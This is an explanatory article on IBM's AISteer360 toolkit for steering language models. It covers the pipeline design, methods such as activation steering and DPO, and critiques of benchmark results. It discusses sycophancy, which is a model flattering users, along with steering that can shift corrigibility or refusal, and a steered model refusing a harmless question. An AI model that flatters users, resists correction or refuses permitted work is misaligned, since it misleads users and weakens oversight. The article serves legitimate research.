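# AISteer360: IBM Research's open-source toolkit for steering language models

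## What AISteer360 is and how its steering pipeline works

AISteer360, short for AI Steerability 360, is an open-source Python library for steering large language models. Steering means any deliberate, usually lightweight change to how a model behaves, such as making it follow instructions more closely or flatter its users less. The library puts steering methods that researchers had published separately behind one programming interface and adds tools for comparing them on a task. Erik Miehling, a staff research scientist, led the IBM Research team that built it. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code.

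The project has no formal release date. IBM had documentation online by September 2025 and announced the toolkit publicly in *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path*, dated 15 October 2025 in IBM Research's blog index. The project's GitHub page, *AISteer360*, still listed no numbered releases in March 2026. People who install the library from there get the code as it stands that day, so any description of it needs a date. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) described the design in *AI Steerability 360*, also in March 2026. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper that July, among the system demonstrations of its annual meeting.

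### Four places to intervene

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed while the model answers. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, that encodes information about the text so far. Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, more from some tokens than from others. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Decoding uses those probabilities to choose the output tokens one at a time.

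Researchers have learned to intervene at all of these points, and Miehling and colleagues see this variety as the problem. Each method tends to have its own "semantics and requirements", so it takes work to find out whether a few examples in the prompt would have had the same effect as a change to the activations. IBM likewise complains on the documentation's home page that inventors build and test their algorithms in isolated settings. Practitioners also combine methods. They may train a model further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and then prompt it to reason step by step. It is then hard to tell which intervention caused which change in the output.

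In AISteer360, a control is a single steering method set up with its parameters. IBM sorts controls by the part of the model they act on. Input control changes the prompt before it reaches the model, for instance by putting worked examples before the question. Structural control changes the weights or the architecture, as fine-tuning does. State control changes the activations or the attention while the model is running, without changing the weights. Output control changes the decoding. Because the categories don't depend on a method's purpose, two methods for suppressing toxic language can belong to different categories, and a user can then combine them. In IBM Research's announcement, Miehling gives the example of combining a topic filter that acts on the activations with a change of style made through decoding.

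### From steer() to generate()

A Python class named SteeringPipeline joins a model to its controls. This description follows the March 2026 version in IBM's *Core*, the reference page for this part of the source code. The user supplies a list of controls and the name of a model hosted on Hugging Face. The pipeline sorts the controls into four slots, one per category, and fills each empty slot with a control that does nothing. It then loads the model, though the user can delay this step for methods that merge several models into a new one, because those methods create the weights themselves.

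The next step is to call steer(), which prepares the controls. Some controls need a full training run, others need a few minutes of computation, and a prompt that takes its examples at random needs almost none. steer() always prepares structural controls first, then state, input and output controls. Each control receives the model as the earlier controls left it, and if a control returns a new model, the later controls receive that one. IBM's *Steering Pipelines*, the documentation's guide to the class, gives layering as the reason for this order. For example, if a pipeline fine-tunes a model and also adds a steering vector (a direction in activation space that strengthens or weakens some behaviour), it computes the vector from the fine-tuned model. In the opposite order, it would compute the vector from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

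A pipeline needs this preparation only once. A second call to steer() returns without doing anything, although the comments in the code mention an error for that case. Calling generate() before steer() raises an error.

When the user calls generate() with a prompt, the input control first rewrites the prompt's tokens. The state control then receives the rewritten prompt and returns a set of hooks. A hook is a function that attaches to a layer of the model and can read or change that layer's values as the model runs. With the hooks in place, the output control runs the entire decoding process. If the user has not chosen an output control, the model decodes as usual. Finally, the pipeline removes the prompt from the start of the result and returns the new tokens.

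The hooks stay attached only during decoding. IBM's *State control*, another page of source code from March 2026, shows that the program attaches them on entering a protected block and detaches them on leaving it, even if an error interrupts the work. A steering vector therefore leaves no change in the model once the answer is complete, whereas the new weights from a structural control stay. Because decoding runs inside this block, an output control that generates several candidate continuations and keeps the best one draws all of them from a model whose activations the state control is already changing. So the combined effect of the two controls is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects.

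### Subtracting sycophancy from Llama 2

The paper's main worked example uses contrastive activation addition (CAA), a state control, to target sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever view the user has expressed. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA.

CAA begins with pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that shows its opposite. The program runs the model on both and records the activation at a chosen layer, then subtracts one from the other. Since the question is the same on both sides, most of what it contributes cancels out. Averaging over many pairs removes further noise and gives the steering vector:

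$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^{+},\,c^{-})\,\in\, D}\left[a_L(p,c^{+}) - a_L(p,c^{-})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ the question, $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ the answers with and without the behaviour, and $a_L$ the activation at layer $L$. During generation, a hook replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + m\,v_L$. Positive values of the multiplier $m$ strengthen the behaviour and negative values weaken it.

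Suppose activations had two numbers instead of the 4,096 in the smallest Llama 2 model. In one pair, the sycophantic text gives the activation (5, 1) and the other text gives (3, 1), a difference of (2, 0). In another pair, the activations are (6, 3) and (2, 1), a difference of (4, 2). The steering vector is the average of the two differences, (3, 1). When the model answers a new question, the layer produces (4, 2). With a multiplier of −0.5, the hook adds (−1.5, −0.5), and the next layer receives (2.5, 1.5).

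For the real run IBM used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with seven billion weights that Meta tuned for conversation. The code is short. Leaving out the preparation of the data, it amounts to this:

```python
caa = CAA(data=train_pairs, layer_id=15,
          multiplier=-10.0, token_scope="all")
pipeline = SteeringPipeline(controls=[caa],
          model_name_or_path="meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf")
pipeline.steer()
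answer = pipeline.generate(**question)
```

IBM's notebook *Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA)*, which contains the complete run, takes its data from a set of 30,168 questions that Anthropic published for testing sycophancy. In each question, a user describes themselves, implies a view, and then asks about politics, philosophy or language research. IBM shuffled the questions, built the vector from 1,000 of them and kept 20 others for the test.

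IBM's set-up differs from the original in several ways. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector only to tokens after the prompt, while IBM also adds it to the prompt's tokens, which changes how the model processes the question. They took activations at the answer letter, whereas IBM takes them at the last token of a text ending in "(A)" or "(B)", which is probably the closing bracket. They found the largest effects at and around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Their published sycophancy example uses multipliers of 2 and −2, and they found that larger multipliers made the text worse. IBM uses −10, which is not necessarily five times as strong because the effect also depends on the vector's length. The notebook includes no test of a smaller multiplier.

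The example printed in the paper mistakenly pairs one user's question with answers to another's. The question comes from a fictional researcher named Jane Doe, who believes that existing techniques, given enough computing power, will solve the important problems in language processing. In IBM's notebook, that question is a training example. The two answers printed beneath it in the paper reply to a different user, who asked whether governments should regulate language-processing systems. Without steering, the model inferred from this user's profile that the user favoured regulation and chose "(A) Agree". With the vector subtracted, its answer began with a statement that it was just an AI assistant without personal opinions, then gave arguments for and against regulation without taking a side.

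The other test questions gave similar results. Fifteen of the 20 unsteered answers side with the user, and the other five decline to take a side. Most of the steered answers decline to take a side, and a few contradict the user. For example, a researcher who saw little use in drawing on other sciences got the reply that "the opposite is true". The effect is uneven. Two users both thought that anonymous peer review does not justify restricting the circulation of papers, but the steered model ended one answer against that view and the other in favour of it.

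IBM concludes in the notebook that the subtraction reduced the model's tendency to agree with the user. The answers make that plausible, but IBM computed no score, so the example illustrates how the method changes the text without establishing how well it works against sycophancy. Perhaps the vector mostly made the model more evasive, since 11 of the 20 steered answers open with the same phrase about being just an AI assistant, and one refuses to promote illegal activities when the question is about the length of prison sentences. It is also unclear how sycophantic the model was before steering. Many of the unsteered answers take the form "I would say that you agree", which may be a guess at what the user thinks rather than flattery. That is a fair way to read a question that follows a page of biography.

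Panickssery and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model 50 new multiple-choice questions for each of seven behaviours and recorded the average probability it assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. For sycophancy, the average was 0.63 without steering and 0.56 with the vector subtracted. Adding the vector should have raised it but lowered it to 0.60. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, subtracting the vector lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.45, and adding it raised the average to 0.83. Sycophancy changed the least of the seven behaviours. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate free-form answers, all seven behaviours, including sycophancy, shifted in the intended direction, so the choice of test matters a good deal. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, because the model only has to read the pairs and none of its weights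 change.

### One control per category

With a single control like this one, a pipeline adds little beyond convenience. Its main purpose is to combine controls, but it accepts at most one from each category, a restriction that isn't apparent from the phrase "multiple controls" in the paper's abstract. IBM's documentation of September 2025 described an extension as "under active development", but in the source code of March 2026, the program still stops with an error before loading the model if a user supplies two controls of the same category. A developer's note beside this check lists combining several methods from one category, in an order the user chooses, as future work. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a later version that allows this.

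A pipeline can use at most one method from each of four categories, which rules out some of the most natural experiments. For example, it cannot combine a steering vector against sycophancy with one for a more formal tone, because both are state controls. Miehling and colleagues point out that research on combining steering methods has so far dealt mainly with combinations of steering vectors. They also give supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO as a typical stack in practice, but a pipeline cannot include both because both change the weights. It can combine worked examples in the prompt with DPO, or a change to the attention with a guided search during decoding.

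Miehling and colleagues also say the toolkit could help to study the effect of composition order, but its fixed sequence greatly limits such study. The pipeline sorts the methods itself, so it makes no difference whether a user lists the prompt method before or after DPO. For many combinations this isn't a problem. A change to the prompt, for example, has to come before decoding in any software. But fine-tuning and activation steering could meaningfully be applied in either order, and a researcher might well want to know whether a vector computed from the original model still works after fine-tuning.

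The March 2026 code allows some ways around these limits if users do part of the work by hand. CAA accepts a ready-made vector in place of training pairs, so a researcher can compute one from the original model and use it in a pipeline that also fine-tunes. Two vectors meant for the same layer and tokens can be combined into one, because adding $m_1v_1$ and then $m_2v_2$ to an activation is the same as adding their sum. Vectors for different layers would need a new control. A pipeline can also load a model from a local folder, so a user can run supervised fine-tuning first, save the result, and apply DPO to it in a second pipeline. The unsteered model in that second pipeline is then the fine-tuned one, so a comparison against it measures only what DPO added. Measuring the combined effect of both stages requires a separate run from the original weights.

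## The steering methods it includes and the evidence behind them

In March 2026, IBM listed ten steering methods on the project's GitHub page, plus wrappers that let the toolkit call two outside libraries. IBM Research had named seven of the ten when it announced the toolkit in October 2025. The three later additions are CAA, activation addition (ActAdd) and inference-time intervention (ITI), all of which add vectors to activations. IBM's own researchers developed two of the ten methods, conditional activation steering (CAST) and self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA). Most of the original experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used models much weaker than those of 2026. They are evidence that a mechanism can work, but a poor guide to how much it would help a current model.

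Miehling and colleagues give each category a formula, in which $p_\theta$ is the original model with weights $\theta$ and $x$ is the prompt. The table's conditions on persistence and access come from IBM's *Steering Controls*, a documentation page from December 2025.

| Category | Steered model | How long the change lasts | Access the method needs | Methods in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$ | Until the user removes the prompt adapter $\sigma$ | The prompt only | Few-shot prompting |
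| Structural | $p_{\theta'}(x)$ | Until the user restores the old weights | The weights, and usually the ability to train them | TRL and MergeKit wrappers |
| State | $p_\theta^{h}(x)$ | While the hooks $h$ are attached | Activations or attention | PASTA, CAST, ActAdd, ITI, CAA |
| Output | $d(p_\theta)(x)$ | While the decoding procedure $d$ is in use | Token probabilities, sometimes activations | RAD, SASA, DeAL, Thinking Intervention |

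The access column matters most to people who use a model through a company's online service, since they can change the prompt but can't attach hooks to the model. AISteer360 users can do both, because the toolkit runs the whole model on their own machine.

### Changing the prompt or the weights

Few-shot prompting is the only input control. Its adapter $\sigma$ adds worked examples to the prompt, and the model continues their pattern. Tom Brown and colleagues made the technique famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly without examples and 71.2% with them.

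The first structural wrapper gives access to TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models further. IBM's *TRL*, a reference page from September 2025, lists four training methods, so the toolkit can do more than the count of ten methods and two wrappers suggests. One is supervised fine-tuning. The other three learn from preferences: DPO, a variant of DPO that uses an anchor model to make training more stable, and a method that repeatedly trains the model on answers it has generated itself.

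DPO needs a prompt $x$, a better answer $y^{+}$ and a worse answer $y^{-}$. Training adjusts the new weights $\theta'$ to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log S\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_{\theta}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_{\theta}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$S$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction is the new model's probability for an answer divided by the original model's. The loss therefore falls when training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the new model stays to the original. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to score answers, a step that DPO avoids.

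Users can run these methods with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training. LoRA freezes a large table of weights $W$ and learns two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it: $W' = W + BA$. The pair is called an adapter. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In IBM's *TRL wrapper*, a notebook from January 2026, the developers fine-tune a small Qwen model in one pipeline, merge the LoRA adapter into its weights, and then run DPO in a second pipeline.

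IBM describes structural changes as persistent, which is true of a merged adapter. An unmerged adapter is a separate set of weights that the user can remove, so in this respect it is more like a hook.

MergeKit, from Arcee AI, combines the weights of existing models to make a new one. The simplest method is a weighted average, $\theta' = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ are the weights of model $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its share. The models must have the same architecture, but no further training is needed.

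### Moving attention towards part of the prompt

Post-hoc attention steering (PASTA) increases the attention a model gives to a passage the user has chosen, such as a list of instructions. Each layer of the model has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to one. PASTA changes those shares without changing the prompt.

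IBM's *PASTA*, a page of source code from March 2026, describes a strength $\alpha$ that multiplies the attention on the chosen passage. In the default mode, the code does this by dividing the attention on the rest of the prompt by $\alpha$ and then rescaling everything to add up to one. If a head gives the instructions 20% of its attention and the rest of the prompt 80%, then with $\alpha = 5$ the 80% becomes 16%, and the instructions end up with 20 parts out of 36, or 56%. The code doesn't divide the attention on tokens that the model has already generated.

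Qingru Zhang and colleagues introduced PASTA in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023). It raised LLaMA-7B's average accuracy by 22% over few-shot prompting across four tasks, which included writing answers in a required format and changing the pronouns in a text. The original method included a search for a small set of attention heads where steering helped. IBM's version has no such search, so users have to choose the heads or layers themselves. In their instruction-following example, Miehling and colleagues select every head in 16 consecutive layers, so the 2023 result is weak evidence for that setting.

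In chat prompts, the March 2026 code also seems to direct the extra attention to slightly the wrong tokens. It counts the chosen passage's token positions after removing the special markers that separate the speakers, but applies those positions to a prompt that still contains the markers. In a Qwen prompt with a system message, three markers come before the user's text, so the extra attention starts and ends three tokens too early. This hardly matters for a long block of instructions, but the extra attention could miss most of a five-word instruction.

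### Steering only some prompts

A steering vector for refusal would normally make a model refuse harmless requests as well. CAST, which several of the toolkit's developers helped to invent, uses a condition vector $c$ to help recognise the prompts that should trigger a refusal and a behaviour vector $v$ to produce it.

The check takes place once, while the model is reading the prompt. According to IBM's *CAST*, the source code from March 2026, the program averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens at a chosen layer, which gives a vector $\bar h$. It then projects $\bar h$ onto the line through $c$ and measures the cosine similarity $s$ between $\bar h$ and its projection:

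$$s = \cos\!\left(\bar h,\ \tanh(P\bar h)\right), \qquad P = \frac{c\,c^{\top}}{c^{\top}c}$$

The function tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. If $s$ falls on the required side of a threshold, hooks add $m\,v$, where $m$ is the strength, to the activations at later layers for the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. The code tests and steers only the first prompt in a batch, so users need to submit prompts one at a time.

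Bruce W. Lee and colleagues tested CAST in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), using harmful requests from Sorry-Bench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. With CAST, the model Hermes 2 Pro refused 90.7% of the harmful requests and 2.2% of the harmless ones, according to *Literature Review*, a summary of the paper by a reader, jeybird248. Ordinary activation steering raised refusals on both sets so much that the models became largely unusable. The test requests were like those used to build the vectors, so these figures don't show how CAST would handle disguised harmful requests.

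Choosing the threshold takes care. IBM's *CAST* notebook from February 2026 makes the same model refuse legal questions, using a threshold of 0.038 at layer 7. The four legal questions scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and the four other requests between 0.039 and 0.042. So the condition applies when a prompt is *less* similar to the "legal" vector, the opposite of what its name suggests. This is possible because reversing the direction of $c$ leaves $P$ unchanged, so the similarity measures how much of the activation lies along the line but not which way it points. The margin is also small, as a request for a short story about a dog scored only 0.0014 above the threshold. IBM took the threshold from an earlier tuning run, where the best setting had an F1 score of 0.829. F1 combines the share of target prompts that a test catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect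 test scores 1.

### Three ways to add a vector

Miehling and colleagues divide any activation steering method into four components. An estimator calculates a direction from data, and a selector chooses where in the model to use it. A transform changes the activations there, while a gate decides at each step whether the transform should run. In March 2026, ActAdd, ITI and CAA shared code built on this pattern:

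| Component | ActAdd | ITI | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Difference between two short prompts, kept separate for each token position | A classifier for every attention head, plus the difference between average activations on true and false statements | Average difference over many pairs of texts |
| Selector | One layer, by default about 20% of the way through the model | The heads with the most accurate classifiers | One layer |
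| Transform | Adds the vectors at matching positions in the prompt | Adds a scaled vector to each selected head | Adds the same vector to every token in the chosen range |
| Gate | Always open | Always open | Always open |

ActAdd needs the least data, a single pair of prompts. IBM's March 2026 notebook *Activation Addition (ActAdd)* subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and multiplies the difference by 5. It adds the result near the start of the prompt, only when the model first processes the prompt. Later tokens are still affected because they draw on the altered ones through attention. Alexander Turner and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, found that it could change the topic and sentiment of a text while largely preserving performance on unrelated tasks. However, any accidental difference between the two prompts also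 goes into the vector. CAA reduces this problem by averaging.

ITI works on individual heads. The smallest LLaMA model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. As IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* sets out, the program trains a simple classifier on each head's activations to separate true statements from false ones. It keeps the 48 heads whose classifiers do best on examples they were not trained on. For each of these heads, it subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones and scales the result to length one, which gives a direction $\hat\theta$. During generation, the hook adds

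$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\hat\theta,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is a strength, set to 15 in the original work. Multiplying by $\sigma$ adapts the size of the change to each head's normal variation. The classifiers only choose the heads; the direction comes from the averages.

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced ITI in 2023 and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also found a trade-off with helpfulness, which is unsurprising because a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer.

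The four components make the differences easy to see, but they don't quite cover everything. ActAdd's gate is always open, but the method acts only on the first pass through the model, so its transform controls the timing. CAST steers only when its condition holds, so it would be the obvious method to give a conditional gate. However, Miehling and colleagues did not include it among the methods built on the shared pattern, and the March 2026 source code handles its condition separately.

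### Choosing different tokens

Before a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more likely the token. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which Haikang Deng and Colin Raffel introduced in 2023, changes these scores with the help of a second model. At each step, it takes the $k$ most likely tokens, has a reward model rate the text as it would read with each of them added, and then adjusts their logits:

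$$z_i' = z_i + \beta\, r_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the original logit of token $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the steering. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, which give them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If their rewards are 0.1 and 0.9 and $\beta$ is 2, the logits become 2.2 and 2.8, and the second token's probability rises to 65%.

The reward model in IBM's version of *RAD* is a modified GPT-2 that outputs a rating for toxicity or some other attribute instead of a next token. In tests on toxicity and sentiment, Deng and Raffel found that RAD did best among methods that change only decoding and matched the best methods that retrain the model. If the reward model wrongly rates a dialect or a medical term as toxic, RAD will steer the language model away from that too.

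SASA uses the language model's own activations instead of a second model. Ching-Yun Ko and colleagues, from IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first train a linear classifier on these activations to separate toxic from harmless text. During decoding, SASA measures which side of the classifier's boundary the text would fall on with each possible next token, and how far from the boundary it would be. This distance replaces the reward in the formula above, so tokens that lead away from the toxic side become more likely. Ko and colleagues evaluated SASA on GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 with seven billion weights and Llama 3.1 with eight billion. One of their tests was RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead models into toxic text. SASA reduced toxicity well below that of the unsteered models, to about the level of the leading detoxification methods of 2024.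 In the toolkit, IBM demonstrates SASA on the original GPT-2.

Decoding-time alignment (DeAL) compares longer stretches of text. With the default settings in IBM's documentation, it generates eight continuations of four tokens each, scores them with a reward function and keeps the best four as starting points for the next round. The reward function can be any code that takes a prompt and a list of continuations and returns a number for each continuation. It could count commas or call another language model. This lets DeAL handle requirements that no single token can satisfy, such as mentioning three given words. The search stops after ten rounds, so if each round adds four tokens, the defaults limit an answer to about 40 tokens.

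James Y. Huang and colleagues, who introduced DeAL in 2024, tested it on requirements that a program can check, such as keywords and length, and on broader aims such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Models met the requirements more often with DeAL than without it, even when the prompt already stated the aim. DeAL slowed decoding because the model has to write many continuations that the search then discards.

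### Where the categories overlap

SASA reads activations but is an output control because it changes only the choice of tokens. Sorting methods by what they change usually works, but the same calculation can sometimes fit two categories. IBM's October 2025 tutorial, *Adding a state control method*, uses the example of a hook that adds a fixed number to everything a layer produces. Storing that number in the layer as a permanent weight could produce identical output, but the method would then be a structural control. CAA could also be implemented this way when it adds the same vector to every token.

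Thinking Intervention inserts or revises text in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Tong Wu, Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed it in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025). For example, the method can start the reasoning with a reminder of an instruction, and the model then continues as if it had written the reminder. With DeepSeek R1 models, it improved accuracy on instruction-following tasks by up to 6.7% compared with ordinary prompting, and raised refusals of unsafe requests by up to 40%.

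IBM classifies ThinkingIntervention as an output control, a category it defines as requiring that "no prompts, hidden states, or weights are altered". Yet the first step in IBM's *ThinkingIntervention* source code from October 2025 is called "Prompt Modification". A user-written function receives the complete prompt and returns a new one, the model generates text from it as usual, and the program then deletes the reasoning. In IBM's *ThinkingIntervention* notebook from November 2025, the prompt asks for a three-day Paris itinerary written without commas, and the function adds "I should ensure that the answer does not use any commas." to the end.

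IBM's choice is defensible because the added sentence comes after the marker that opens the model's turn and the tag that starts its reasoning, where output would normally be. But the code does not enforce this placement. The function could also rewrite the user's question, and only the deletion of the reasoning at the end distinguishes the method from an input control.

The label matters because a pipeline accepts only one control per category, so users can combine Thinking Intervention with few-shot prompting but not with RAD, SASA or DeAL. IBM's *API reference* from March 2026 shows that the pipeline prepares the state control's hooks before the output control starts. So if a user combined PASTA with an intervention that puts new text before the chosen passage, PASTA would still direct attention to the passage's old positions.

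The code also removes the special markers that separate the system message, the user's turn and the model's turn when it converts the prompt to text and back. In the Paris example, only the unsteered model received these markers, so the missing commas can't be attributed to the reminder alone.

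## What the toolkit's own benchmarks found

The inventors of these methods tested them on different models and tasks and scored them differently, so their results don't show which method a user should choose. AISteer360 includes classes for testing several methods on the same model and questions. In March 2026, IBM featured three such studies on the project's GitHub page, covering instruction following, common-sense questions and truthfulness. All three use Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, which are very small by 2026 standards.

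### How a comparison works

The UseCase class defines a task with test data, code that gets the model's answer for each item, and metrics that score the answers. A metric can be an ordinary program, such as one that checks for commas, or it can use another language model to score the answer.

The Benchmark class runs a list of pipelines on one use case. An empty pipeline, which runs the same model without steering, serves as the baseline. In the March 2026 source code, which IBM's *Benchmark* reproduces, the class prepares each pipeline once with steer() and then runs the test as many times as the user chooses. It saves the generated texts with the scores, so users can read the answers behind a surprising score. The repeated trials capture randomness in generating answers but not in training. Five trials of a fine-tuned model all test the same trained weights, and a second training run might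 produce a better or worse model.

With ControlSpec, the user fixes some of a control's parameters and lists values to try for the others. If a pipeline has two controls with three values each, the benchmark runs all nine combinations. The user can then look for the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on one measure without losing on another.

All three studies use the same questions to choose the best setting and to measure its performance. Part of that setting's lead over the others is usually luck, so the setting would probably do slightly worse on new questions.

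### Three methods that made a model follow fewer instructions

IFEval is a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. In the original prompts, the task and the instructions often share a sentence. IBM made a version called Split-IFEval that lists the instructions separately, because users of PASTA have to specify which words it should emphasise.

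An earlier notebook, IBM's *Instruction Following*, compares three methods on 50 of these prompts. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, always output the most likely next token, so each pipeline needed only one run.

| Pipeline | Prompts with every instruction met | Individual instructions met |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% | 51% |
| PASTA | 20% | 28% |
| DeAL | 20% | 32% |
| Thinking Intervention | 26% | 45% |

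All three methods made the model worse at the task they were supposed to improve. Drops of 24 to 30 percentage points are unlikely to be chance, even with only 50 prompts. But the settings may have caused more of the drop than the methods themselves.

For PASTA, IBM chose layers 8 and 9, a strength of 0.01 and a mode called "exclude", which multiplies the attention on everything outside the chosen passage by the strength. With a single instruction, this is equivalent to a strength of 100 in the default mode. With several instructions, the March 2026 code repeats the step for each one, and each time it counts the others as outside text. If a prompt has three instructions, the code multiplies the attention on each of them by 0.01 twice, reducing it to a ten-thousandth of its original weight, and the attention on the rest of the prompt three times, reducing it to a millionth. It doesn't reduce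 the attention on the model's own output, so once the model has begun its answer, the affected heads attend almost entirely to what it has already written. If the notebook ran on similar code, that alone could explain the poor score.

The DeAL result is stranger, because IBM used the test metric itself as DeAL's reward, which should have given the method an unfair advantage. IBM's October 2025 implementation of DeAL returns the text with the highest reward from any round of the search. If the reward worked as intended, then for 40 of the 50 prompts no candidate met every instruction, although ordinary decoding met every instruction for 25. Even an unfinished candidate would pass if the only instruction were to avoid commas. A mistake in the set-up seems more likely than a real weakness of DeAL, especially since its inventors found that it helped with this kind of requirement.

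Thinking Intervention had a more mixed effect. The percentages correspond to 39 of 76 instructions met without steering and 34 with it, a loss of five, but the number of prompts with every instruction met fell by 12. The steered model must therefore have met at least seven instructions that the unsteered model missed, while failing others. The method was designed for models trained to reason before they answer, which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is not.

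### Finding a better strength for PASTA

Miehling and colleagues returned to PASTA and instruction following in their March 2026 paper, with the same model but very different settings:

| | Earlier notebook | March 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 and 9, all heads | 8 to 23, all heads |
| Mode | "exclude" | "include", the default |
| Strength | 0.01 (equivalent to 100 in the default mode for one instruction) | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 |
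| Trials | 1 | 10 |
| Scores | Instructions met | Instructions met, and general quality as rated by a reward model |

They found a "sweet spot" at a strength of about 10 to 15. Above that range, the model followed fewer instructions and the quality of its answers fell further. They present the results as a graph and give no figures comparing the best setting with the unsteered model.

Increasing the strength may eventually hurt because it draws attention away from the rest of the prompt, which includes the task. If a head normally gives the instructions 20% of its attention, it gives them 71% at a strength of 10 and 88% at 30. A strongly steered model may therefore avoid commas but stray from its topic. In the earlier notebook, even a prompt with a single instruction had a strength equivalent to 100, which would give the instructions 96% of the attention in this example, though only in two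 layers. The notebook is therefore weak evidence against PASTA and better evidence that a single untested setting can make a method look harmful.

### Worked examples against fine-tuning

CommonsenseQA consists of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question is where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the correct answer is a bank. IBM's *Commonsense MCQA* benchmark uses 50 of these questions to compare few-shot prompting with DPO applied through a LoRA adapter.

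IBM presented each question 20 times with the options in a different order, and repeated the whole test five times. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly, apparently by majority over the 20 orders. Positional bias measures how far the model is from choosing each letter equally often. Because the correct answer moves around, a model without this bias should choose A about as often as E and score close to zero.

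| Setting | Accuracy, 0.5B model | Positional bias, 0.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Positional bias, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.2% | 0.075 | 76.0% | 0.015 |
| 1 example | 38.4% | 0.128 | 73.6% | 0.025 |
| 5 examples | 42.8% | 0.117 | 76.4% | 0.023 |
| 10 examples | 46.8% | 0.113 | 76.8% | 0.023 |
| 25 examples | 52.0% | 0.093 | 78.8% | 0.026 |
| 50 examples | 52.8% | 0.087 | 78.4% | 0.029 |
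| 100 examples | 48.0% | 0.083 | 80.0% | 0.025 |
| DPO with LoRA | 62.4% | 0.093 | 85.2% | 0.026 |

DPO was the most accurate method on both models, and the best few-shot setting achieved roughly half of its improvement. But DPO used far more data. It trained on 38,964 pairs, each matching the correct answer to one of 9,741 questions with one of the four wrong answers, while a few-shot prompt contained at most 100 examples. The result is useful to someone who already has thousands of labelled questions and a powerful graphics processor, but it is weak evidence about which method is better for someone with 100 questions.

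The small test also limits how much the differences can show. For an accuracy of 80% on 50 questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

or nearly 6 percentage points. On the larger model, DPO's lead over the best few-shot setting was 5.2 points. The real uncertainty about that lead is probably smaller, because both methods answered the same questions and the easy ones don't separate them. The five trials don't help much here, since they repeat the same 50 questions. IBM had 1,221 test questions available and used 50 "for speed".

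IBM also notes that a single example lowered accuracy on both models, by 4.8 and 2.4 points, though drops this small could be chance. The rise in positional bias on the smaller model, from 0.075 to 0.128, is much less likely to be chance because the scores barely varied between trials. The model may have tended to copy the letter from its only example. The bias fell again with more examples, but it stayed above the unsteered model's in every steered setting, including DPO.

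An earlier version of IBM's *Commonsense MCQA* gave the opposite ranking. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, few-shot prompting with 25 correct and 25 incorrect examples produced 93% correct answers, compared with 65% for DPO and 61% without steering. The code sets the number of questions to 50, but the printed standard deviations are consistent only with 100 answers, from five questions in 20 orders each. With so few questions, the ranking is very weak evidence of which method works better.

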